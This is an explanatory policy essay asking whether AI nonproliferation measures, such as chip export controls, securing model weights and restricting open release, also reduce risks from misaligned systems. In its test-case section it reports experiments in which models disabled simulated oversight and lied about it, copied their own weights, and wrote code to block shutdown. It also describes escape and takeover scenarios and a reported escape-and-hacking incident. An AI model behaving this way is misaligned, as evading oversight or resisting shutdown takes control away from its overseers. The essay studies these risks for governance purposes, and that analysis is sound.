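# Can an AI nonproliferation regime aimed at misuse also reduce the risks from AI systems themselves?

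## What a nonproliferation regime controls, and two kinds of danger from AI

An AI nonproliferation regime is a set of agreements, controls and checks meant to keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading. The idea comes from nuclear weapons policy, in which governments have long tracked uranium and plutonium and restricted their export. Advocates of a similar regime for AI propose tracking specialised chips, guarding the files that contain a trained model, and screening the model's users. Some of these measures already exist, including export controls on AI chips.

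A nonproliferation regime usually targets outsiders such as terrorist groups, criminal gangs and rogue states. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks with China would work out best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. That aim does not settle what American and Chinese developers may build themselves. Bessent also wanted the United States to keep its lead and did not want to stifle innovation, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

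Yet some of the worst outcomes that researchers describe begin with a developer that holds its chips and models legally. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein describes two dangers: malevolent people who get hold of AI for chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and models that deceive their developers and try to go rogue. A nonproliferation regime is clearly suited to the first danger. Whether it also reduces the second depends on what it controls and who is subject to those controls.

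### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units in a network. Developers train the model by feeding text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised AI chips.

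Training a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. But copying the system's weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away the developer's safeguards. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

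A regime therefore has to guard both chips, which are scarce, physical and hard to make, and weights, which are a file. Neither is much use without the other. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining a model after its initial training and from giving it more compute while it works on a problem. This strengthens the case for watching chips, because a thief who steals the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but has few chips will get less out of it than the developer does.

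### Misuse, misalignment, loss of control and recklessness

*Misuse* is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with an AI system. For example, a gang misuses a model by having it write ransomware, and the model does what the gang wants.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and the researchers could not have known this from its training scores, because reaching that location had always meant getting the coin.

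*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system, or no longer make the decisions in practice. For example, people would lose control of an AI agent if it copied its weights to rented servers in a dozen countries, kept earning enough to pay the rent, and nobody could find all the copies.

*Reckless development* occurs when a permitted developer, or its government, builds or uses AI faster than it can make the AI safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that testing a model's defences and the safeguards that contain it uses compute that could have sped up development. A company in a close race can therefore gain time by skipping the tests.

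These four terms refer to different kinds of things. Misuse concerns a person's intention, misalignment concerns a system's aims, and loss of control is a result that either may produce. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the case in which someone orders an agent to escape human control from the case that worries more researchers, in which a system undermines control because it is misaligned. Misalignment alone may do no more than spoil a game. They name three conditions for a severe loss of control: the system needs the capabilities to undermine control, it needs a propensity to use them that way, and people have to deploy it where it has the access and the opportunity. Even if no one smuggles a chip or steals a file, all three conditions can hold inside the data centre of an authorised developer, meaning a company or state project that the regime allows to hold and build the most capable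 AI.

The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control, but their evidence stops at December 2025. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and withheld it from the public. An escaped system would need to be able to break into computers, among other skills.

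### Who holds it, how much, and how carefully

Nonproliferation regulates who holds a thing. The standard model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty contains the political and legal commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency provides verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping to an agreement.

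Arms control regulates *how much* of a weapon its holders have. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up missile defences that they could have built, rather than shutting out a newcomer. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same distinction to AI. They say an arms-control deal would limit how the parties themselves develop and deploy models, whereas an exchange of best practices, which they prefer, would not require such limits.

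Safety regulation governs how those who have the technology handle it. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the EU's clearest statement up to then of how frontier developers should test and secure their models.

Chernobyl illustrates that preventing misuse and preventing accidents are separate jobs. The Soviet Union was a recognised nuclear power running its own reactor, and keeping all nuclear material from terrorists would not have prevented the meltdown. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, both of which began with a permitted operator, as disasters that better safeguards could have helped to prevent.

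Proposals mix the three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. In the works on strategy, nonproliferation for AI mostly means controlling key inputs, with chips in place of fissile material and model weights also to be secured. But one plan in the review, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", has three commitments: participating states regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. The first is safety regulation and the third is nonproliferation. A plan's name therefore doesn't reliably show whom the plan binds, and each commitment has to be examined separately.

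Hatz also reports a complaint about such designs that critics earlier made about the nuclear regime. A club of technologically advanced states decides who may have the technology, and the gap between members and everyone else may widen. This complaint is about fairness, but it also bears on safety, because a rule about who may hold a technology places few requirements on those allowed to hold it.

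Controls against outsiders may still do something about members, because both kinds of danger involve the same chips and weights. A chip register built to catch smugglers also records where the large legal data centres are, and a barrier that stops a thief from copying weights out of a building might also stop a misaligned model from doing so. The extent of this spillover varies by instrument.

### Four test cases

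A regime's reach is easier to judge against specific cases than against "AI risk" in general. The four cases below differ in whom the regime would have to stop. Two begin with an outsider, and the other two begin with a signatory (a state that has joined the agreement), together with the developers under its law.

1. *Outsider attack.* A terrorist group uses a model for a biological or cyber attack. Hendrycks and colleagues start from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. With limited expertise it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, and the three authors argue that a similar group with step-by-step guidance from an AI system could do far worse. Developers take the possibility seriously. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude that the models would help novices to develop biological or chemical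 weapons, though Bengio and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds such people back.

2. *Outsider release.* An individual deliberately sets loose an agent without safeguards. Somebody has tried a feeble version: "ChaosGPT", an agent with instructions to cause harm, accomplished nothing. The motive need not be malice. Some people believe that less human control over AI would be a good thing, and others may grow attached to a system and want to free it from its restrictions. Once the agent is out, no person directs what it does, so the case begins as misuse and turns into loss of control.

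3. *Developer accident.* An authorised developer's own system acts against its instructions and gets out. Nobody has stolen anything and nobody wants harm. Laboratory tests have produced fragments of this case. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, and in at least one study a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own weights. Goldstein mentions a stress test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block its own shutdown. Experimenters arranged these scenes, sometimes with instructions that pushed hard in one direction. The tests establish that such behaviour can occur. They are weak evidence about how often it would occur in ordinary work.

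4. *Signatory race.* A government or company hands AI research to AI systems faster than it can check them, in order to stay ahead of a rival. Unlike an accident, this involves a decision, and the people who take it may know the risk quite well and think that falling behind is worse.

A race between signatories makes a developer accident more likely, so the two will often occur together, but they need different remedies. A careless or unlucky developer may welcome better tests and stronger containment, while one that is racing already knows about the tests and has to be restrained or reassured about its rival.

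### The three routes in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The fullest attempt to cover nonproliferation and loss of control in one plan is the paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They treat AI as a matter of national security, with threats from rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that slip from human control. They see three ways that control could be lost.

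People could lose control of AI systems by gradually coming to depend on them, even if nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions. Hendrycks and colleagues call this erosion of control. Firms first let AI systems write emails and handle administrative work. Later the systems run projects, supervise departments and manage supply chains that no human could fully oversee. Firms that refuse to hand over this work fall behind firms that accept. Each step saves time or money and makes the next harder to avoid, while people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. At some point, switching the systems off would shut down much of the economy. Armed forces face the same pressure, since one without AI would be outmatched.

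The danger from an unleashed agent is much more sudden. Someone releases a capable system with no safeguards, perhaps with the instruction to "survive and spread". The paper uses North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as a model for how such an agent might support itself. The agent could steal money in the same way and use it to pay for copies of itself in scattered data centres. The paper then describes how it could use hijacked robots and biological weapons to defeat humanity, which is a good deal more speculative than the theft and the copying.

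Hendrycks and colleagues argue most fully for the route they call "intelligence recursion", or runaway automated research. The term covers fully autonomous AI research and development, but not human researchers working with AI assistance. If one system did world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and its owner ran 10,000 copies, the copies would together work at the speed of a million researchers. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall gain to a factor of ten, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. People would then have to supervise fast-changing systems with safeguards designed for earlier ones, and they could not test the later stages without running the risk they wanted to study. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that in a full-speed recursion loss of control is "highly likely and the default", even with the best safeguards available in 2025. They reached this conclusion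 by reasoning about feedback and oversight, and nobody had tested it experimentally.

A government might take this step to gain lasting superiority over every rival, and the authors expect that officials in a race could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a ten per cent risk is more than thirty thousand times as large.

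The strategy has three lines of effort. The first is deterrence, in which each great power expects rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens them. The second, nonproliferation, keeps chips, weights and dangerous capabilities from rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, covers domestic chip factories, military adoption, laws for AI agents and political stability. Deterrence and nonproliferation apply to different opponents. Threats can influence a superpower's intentions because it has something to lose. Terrorists are less predictable, so it is safer to limit what they can do. The strategy matches each threat to a line of effort, and the test cases fit this scheme as follows.

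| Test case | Route to loss of control | Main remedy according to Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider attack | None; they treat terrorism as a separate threat | Nonproliferation |
| Outsider release | Unleashed agent | Nonproliferation |
| Developer accident | Runaway research, if the system was doing AI research; otherwise no route of its own | Deterrence for runaway research; safeguards at the developer for individual systems |
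| Signatory race | Runaway research | Deterrence |
| No matching case | Gradual dependence | Competitiveness |

Gradual dependence matches none of the four cases because there is nobody for a regime to stop. No outsider has obtained anything, no system has disobeyed, and there may be no single decision that an inspector could call reckless. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and discuss it separately from the active kind. The existing evidence concerns individuals' skills. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI support for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. This is far from a society that cannot switch off its machines, but the theory requires the same mechanism. As a remedy, the competitiveness chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI forecasts for decision-makers and a legal duty for agents to keep their human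 principals informed. But it also urges states to adopt AI quickly in the economy and the armed forces, which is how the dependence arises. The paper recognises the danger in the military case and calls for explicit human approval of severe or escalatory attacks.

The paper's summary of threats and responses omits the developer accident, in which a single misaligned system escapes from a company's servers with no recursion under way. The nonproliferation chapter covers this case under "AI security", where it recommends monitoring, containment and methods for shaping a model's values, and compares these to the double-walled tanks of a chemical plant. By the distinctions above, these measures are safety regulation under a nonproliferation heading. They would bind the authorised developer, and a state could adopt every other measure in the chapter, from chip tracking to user screening, without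 them.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on nonproliferation alone, because they think the threats "call for more than a single remedy". Even against terrorists, they regard it as a way to buy time while societies become more resilient. A government that adopted only their nonproliferation measures would have their main answer to the outsider attack and the outsider release, but it would lack their remedy for a race between signatories, on which their whole strategy depends.

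## Controlling who gets AI chips

Governments can control chips more easily than model weights. Only a handful of factories make leading chips, each chip has a serial number, and a chip is of little use for training a frontier model unless it is housed with thousands of others. How much chip controls restrict a signatory's own companies depends on who must apply for permission, and for what.

### From the factory to the data centre

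Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with power over one of these firms can affect the whole supply. The United States has such power through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

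The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of controlled chips. It can start from a presumption of refusal or judge each application individually, and it can attach conditions to a licence. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

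A licence covers one sale, and the buyer may later resell the chips or move them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Proposals for a chip register would address this problem by keeping a current record of who owns each chip and where it is, and by requiring every transfer to be reported. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers of its chips with those in the register.

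Features built into the chips could also help enforce these controls. In a location check, a server at a known place sends a chip a signal, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A stricter design would let the chip run only while it held a valid digital permit that had to be renewed periodically, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its permit expired. Both designs fail if the owner can extract the key or disable the check, and a smuggler with physical possession of the chip would have plenty of time to attempt either.

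A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some such mechanism for exported chips within a year of becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose among about four options, including location checks and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the main criticism doesn't depend on it. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can remove the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits.

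None of these steps covers chip rental. A company in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet while the chip stays at its registered location.

### What the United States controls at the end of 2026

BIS has extended its controls on AI chips in stages since October 2022. The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing and controlled some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

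Meanwhile, the government had loosened its controls on sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 there, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of what firms had sought permission to ship, according to congressional committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Four companies that the Pentagon lists as having military backing got clearance for 272,000 chips between them, including 150,000 for Tencent. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites unnamed sources who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

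Far fewer chips arrived. That official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee in July that "very few" had been shipped, and AsiaOne mentions later reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Beijing caused part of the obstruction. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let in its first deliveries only in August, under its own import licences, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. The number of licences is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers gained.

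The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers the renting of computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) had already told exporters to seek licences when the chips were for such companies themselves.

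"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates roughly by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The rule combines the totals of data centres that share resources through a network, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among those sites. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips would then need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

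The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Stan notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for those five countries if monthly reports are filed. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

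Congress may tighten these controls. On 3 December, a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval party leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the bills had become law by early December.

The licensing rules depend mainly on the customer's nationality. This makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it is poorly suited to the terrorist group in the first test case, since such a group has no headquarters in an embargoed country and would never rent 760 chips. The rules also don't cover the American companies that train most of the leading models.

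### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Even a regime aimed at terrorists would have trouble with its chip controls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. She accepts that AI may soon help people carry out mass-casualty attacks, and that some groups would try, but she disagrees that a strict and lasting nonproliferation regime is the answer.

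A *frontier target* is the most capable system at a given time. Training it takes more compute every year, so a government can track who is at the frontier by watching a small number of very large clusters. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making smallpox. The cost of reaching that level falls as researchers find more efficient methods and chips improve. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and training one gets cheaper over time.

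Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bomb-makers need less uranium every year. At first inspectors watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become less effective even as they intrude on more people.

How quickly this happens depends on the rate of decline. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured one part of it. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose that a dangerous capability first takes a cluster of 100,000 chips, and ask when 8 chips, enough to fit in a basement, could do the same training in the same time. With a halving time of *h*, the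 wait is

$$t = h \times \log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000}{8}\right) \approx 13.6\,h$$

At 8 months per halving, this is about nine years. The same formula gives the date when the training would need only 760 chips, the number at which the November rule starts to apply.

| Compute needed halves every | Years until 760 chips are enough | Years until 8 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.9 | 5.7 |
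| 8 months | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 14 months | 8.2 | 15.9 |

These figures reflect only better methods. If chips also doubled in speed every two years, the middle estimate for 8 chips would fall from nine years to a little under seven. The measurement stops in 2023, and methods may have improved faster since then. It also covers how well models predict text rather than how well they assist an attacker.

Nine years would be a respectable delay for an export control, but Toner's estimate is much shorter, often only "a couple of years" from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. For the computing power needed for training to fall that far in two years, it would have to halve in less than two months, which is far outside the range that Ho and colleagues found. Both figures can be right, because Toner compares training a model with running it, and running a finished model takes far fewer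 chips. An outsider who can download a capable open-weight model, or steal one, doesn't have to train it. The nine-year estimate therefore applies only to outsiders who have to start from nothing, and few would. For everyone else, the delay from chip controls depends on how long the weights stay unreleased and safe from theft.

### Using the delay

Toner's alternative uses the same delay between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when anyone can have it. She calls this period, in which defenders know what is coming, an *adaptation buffer*, and proposes using it to make society more resilient. For cyberattacks, this could mean training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective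 equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She offers these as rough ideas and says she is not an expert in either field.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice, so that work on defences can begin sooner. The other is to delay the spread of those abilities. Toner accepts limited nonproliferation for this purpose, such as the lag of months or years before open models match the private frontier, but she opposes denial as a permanent policy.

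Some supporters of longer denial told Toner that they never meant it to be permanent either. They expect AI to advance so fast that a year or two of denial will be enough, and many of them worry about an AI takeover at least as much as about terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time to build resilience, although Toner reads them as wanting to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long denial should last and how far the state may intrude to maintain it.

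Another reply is that defenders will always have a better model than attackers. If terrorists get last year's AI, governments can use this year's to find flaws in their own software or design a vaccine. Toner thinks this works to some extent. But someone still has to install the fix in a hospital's software, or produce the vaccine and get people vaccinated. That work has to happen during the buffer, so the reply supports her programme.

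Toner acknowledges that very fast progress is the hardest case for her position. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of superintelligent systems, she would not be optimistic about humanity's chances. Someone who favours denial could reply that if adaptation takes five years and the buffer lasts two, three more years of denial would help a great deal. That argument is sound, but in those later years the necessary cluster shrinks towards something that fits in a basement, so a government would need the most surveillance for the least reliable part of the delay.

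Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), though from a different forecast. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will largely set the pace at which AI changes the world. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, attackers would presumably also need time to put a new capability to use, which would lengthen the buffer. But hospitals and water companies are slow for the same reasons, and they have more to change.

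Resilience does not extend easily to dangers that come from the AI itself. Toner explicitly excludes takeover and loss of control from her argument. She is much less confident that adaptation would help there, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Better-defended power grids would still hamper an escaped AI system that tried to break into them, but only as a side effect of a strategy meant for other threats.

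### A limit on who trains, but not on what they do

The falling cost of older capabilities matters much less when controls target frontier models. Each new generation of these models has needed a bigger cluster, and Toner puts the largest at possibly hundreds of thousands of leading chips, too many to assemble in secret from a few smuggled shipments. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone who wants eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can build a world-class cluster.

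Chip controls work better on companies and states that want to train frontier models than on terrorists and rogue actors, against whom they weaken every year. A developer accident or a race between signatories would come from those companies and states. Yet governments and advocates often justify the controls by pointing to terrorists and rogue actors. Toner suspects that some advocates know about this mismatch and talk about bioterrorism because a fear of AI takeover sounds "wacky". In her view, they end up arguing publicly for a regime that would be both invasive and ineffective, when they could have made a better case for what they actually want.

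But the control governs only who gets the chips. A company that has them may train whatever it likes, as fast as it likes. For example, the conditions for H200 licences in the January rule cover the volume of sales, military end uses and unauthorised remote users. A Chinese company could have met them while using every one of its chips for automated AI research with no safety testing. An American company does not need a licence to fill a data centre at home with chips.

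Current US chip controls treat Chinese developers as outsiders. If China signed an agreement with the United States, its leading developers would presumably become authorised, and rules based on a customer's nationality would have to be replaced by rules about conduct. Chip controls do not include such rules, but they produce information that could help someone enforce them.

### What chip records could give to inspectors

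If two signatories agreed to limit their largest training runs, each would want to know how many chips the other had and where they were. A register could supply both. Factory records show how many chips went into a country, and the register shows how many are in declared data centres. If a million went in and the register accounts for 950,000, the other 50,000 may be broken, in a warehouse or in a secret data centre. That many H200s would make more than sixty clusters of the size at which the November rule applies. Inspectors would not know where the missing chips were, but they would know how large a violation those chips could support.

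Location checks would narrow the search by showing inspectors which chips are far from where they should be. Features built into the chips might later reveal something about how they are used as well. Toner is pessimistic about using such features to stop terrorists, but finds them potentially promising for verifying agreements on advanced AI between the United States and China, though only after much more technical work. Location alone cannot distinguish a chip that serves a shopping site from one that trains a frontier model. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the training runs themselves, and signatories would have to agree to this by treaty.

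The records now expected would be too one-sided to verify an agreement. The Chip Security Act covers chips that go to a foreign country or move within one, so it would provide no information about data centres in Virginia or Texas. An American register would also omit chips made by Chinese companies, which James reports already dominate the Chinese market. The register would have to include every party's large clusters, wherever the chips came from. China would probably not accept a system that covered only its own data centres. The United States would have to open its registers too, and no American chip rule so far requires that.

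### The four test cases

Chip controls can delay an *outsider attack*, but not for long. They help most in the first few years after a dangerous ability appears, provided that attackers cannot get the model's weights, and their value depends on what defenders do with the extra time. The American rules of 2026 do little to create this delay because they focus on Chinese companies and large quantities of chips.

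The delay is the same for an *outsider release*. Copies of the agent also need chips to run on, so it could be harder for the agent to spread to many machines if cloud companies screened their customers or chips needed regular authorisation. A few copies on ordinary hardware would still escape notice, as would an agent that hijacked legitimate customers' machines.

A *developer accident* starts on chips the developer holds legally, so export licences do not make one less likely. If a system escaped, a register could help investigators find large clusters where it might be running, and an authorisation system could switch those clusters off. That would require hardware that is not yet in general use, and officials would have to notice the escape in time.

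Chip controls have the most power in a *signatory race*, but there is also the least agreement about how to use it. The controls can hold back a rival but don't limit the party that is ahead. Domino Theory describes how American experts split over this in May 2026, after news that Washington and Beijing were considering talks on AI. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on chip controls, wants to tighten them so that the United States can develop the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also favours tighter controls, because it thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release products before making them safe. Paul Triolo, a consultant, replies that a policy of denial makes technical talks about safety harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would go further and consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Under his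 plan, the controls would restrain a race mainly through what China agreed to in return for chips, so the pact would have to include the limits on development.

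## Securing model weights and restricting open release

Chip controls do little against an outsider who already has a finished model, so a nonproliferation regime also has to guard the weights. Discussion of how much this reduces the dangers from the models themselves was largely theoretical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

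### How weights get out

An attacker can break into a developer's network and copy a model's weights. Someone who works there can copy them for money, under pressure or out of conviction. The developer can also publish them.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about insiders at least as much as about hackers. They describe a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country, where officials demand confidential research ideas before letting the researcher leave. Such ideas can help a rival train a similar model, and a firewall can't stop people from carrying them out in their heads. Other insiders might release weights because they think that everyone should have the technology or that AI systems should be free. As an example of the second view, the paper quotes Rich Sutton, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, who has said that "succession to AI is inevitable", though holding that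 opinion is very different from stealing weights.

Most developers accept that they have to guard against theft of model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluation group METR, found weight security in 11 companies' policies. Only nine had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

Publication differs from the other routes because it is legal and gives the weights to everyone at once. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly fix a weak safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this and cannot find the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to publishing a "cookbook" for biological weapons, which anyone could use indefinitely. They therefore think that publicly releasing a model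 able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it. Some of the people who download the weights may lack a superpower's reasons not to start an epidemic.

### Security that stops terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to defeat well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders. Companies would give access to the weights only to people who need it, and would put several barriers in the way of everyone else. Some of the suggested measures are simple, such as closing the blinds during internal presentations. Companies could also announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that the weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. Governments would relax the laws that limit background checks, tell companies what spy agencies know about hackers, and help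 companies share information about dismissed employees who posed a high security risk.

The three authors deliberately recommend less security than it would take to keep out the most capable states. They think that level of security could take years to reach and would cripple the companies it was meant to protect. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would struggle to get security clearances. Dismissing all these people would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

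There is also a strategic reason not to seal laboratories completely. Their plan for preventing a reckless race depends on rivals being able to see a dangerous project and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say security would need to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state actors but weak enough for countries to watch and disrupt one another's projects. They leave open whether security will settle at that level. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier development.

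Even if companies start with security that stops terrorists but not superpowers, it may not stay at that level. That level depends on a wide gap between what the two can break into. AI systems that are good at hacking would shrink this gap, because a small group could then attempt attacks that used to take an intelligence agency. A company would have to keep raising its defences just to stop the same terrorists, and could end up shutting out the superpowers as well.

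Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree to prohibit the release of weights for models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. They expect rival states to agree for the same reason those states joined the Biological Weapons Convention, because a self-replicating pathogen also endangers the country that made it. This rule would restrain signatories as well as outsiders, since lawful developers could no longer publish the weights of such models, though they could still build and run them.

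The virology threshold also leaves a gap. An agent released by an individual, as in the outsider case, would need to break into computers and earn money, and it could do both without any knowledge of virology. The proposal allows for other thresholds, and one for hacking would fit that case better, though it would be much more contentious.

### The dispute over open-weight models

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest models that American companies sell. That gap is short for a regime meant to keep an ability from spreading. In August, after its own models had hacked another company, OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities", but it gave no date. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so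 it has a commercial interest in warning about open ones, though its prediction only extends the existing pattern.

Barnett and Scher think that open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. They are pessimistic about the main alternative to restricting models, letting them spread while investing heavily in defence, because some weapons, such as biological ones, look much easier to use than to defend against. Toner, by contrast, puts most of her hope in such defences.

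Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, running on its own machines, to fight the breach by OpenAI's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A victim that runs a model itself doesn't have to send stolen passwords and private logs to another company, or hope that the company's filters will accept a request to analyse attack code. One case cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers, but it does show that a ban would take a useful tool away from people with a legitimate need for it.

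Open release may also help safety, because outside researchers who have the weights can study a model's internals and test it for misalignment without the developer's permission. A ban on open release would leave them dependent on whatever access the developer grants.

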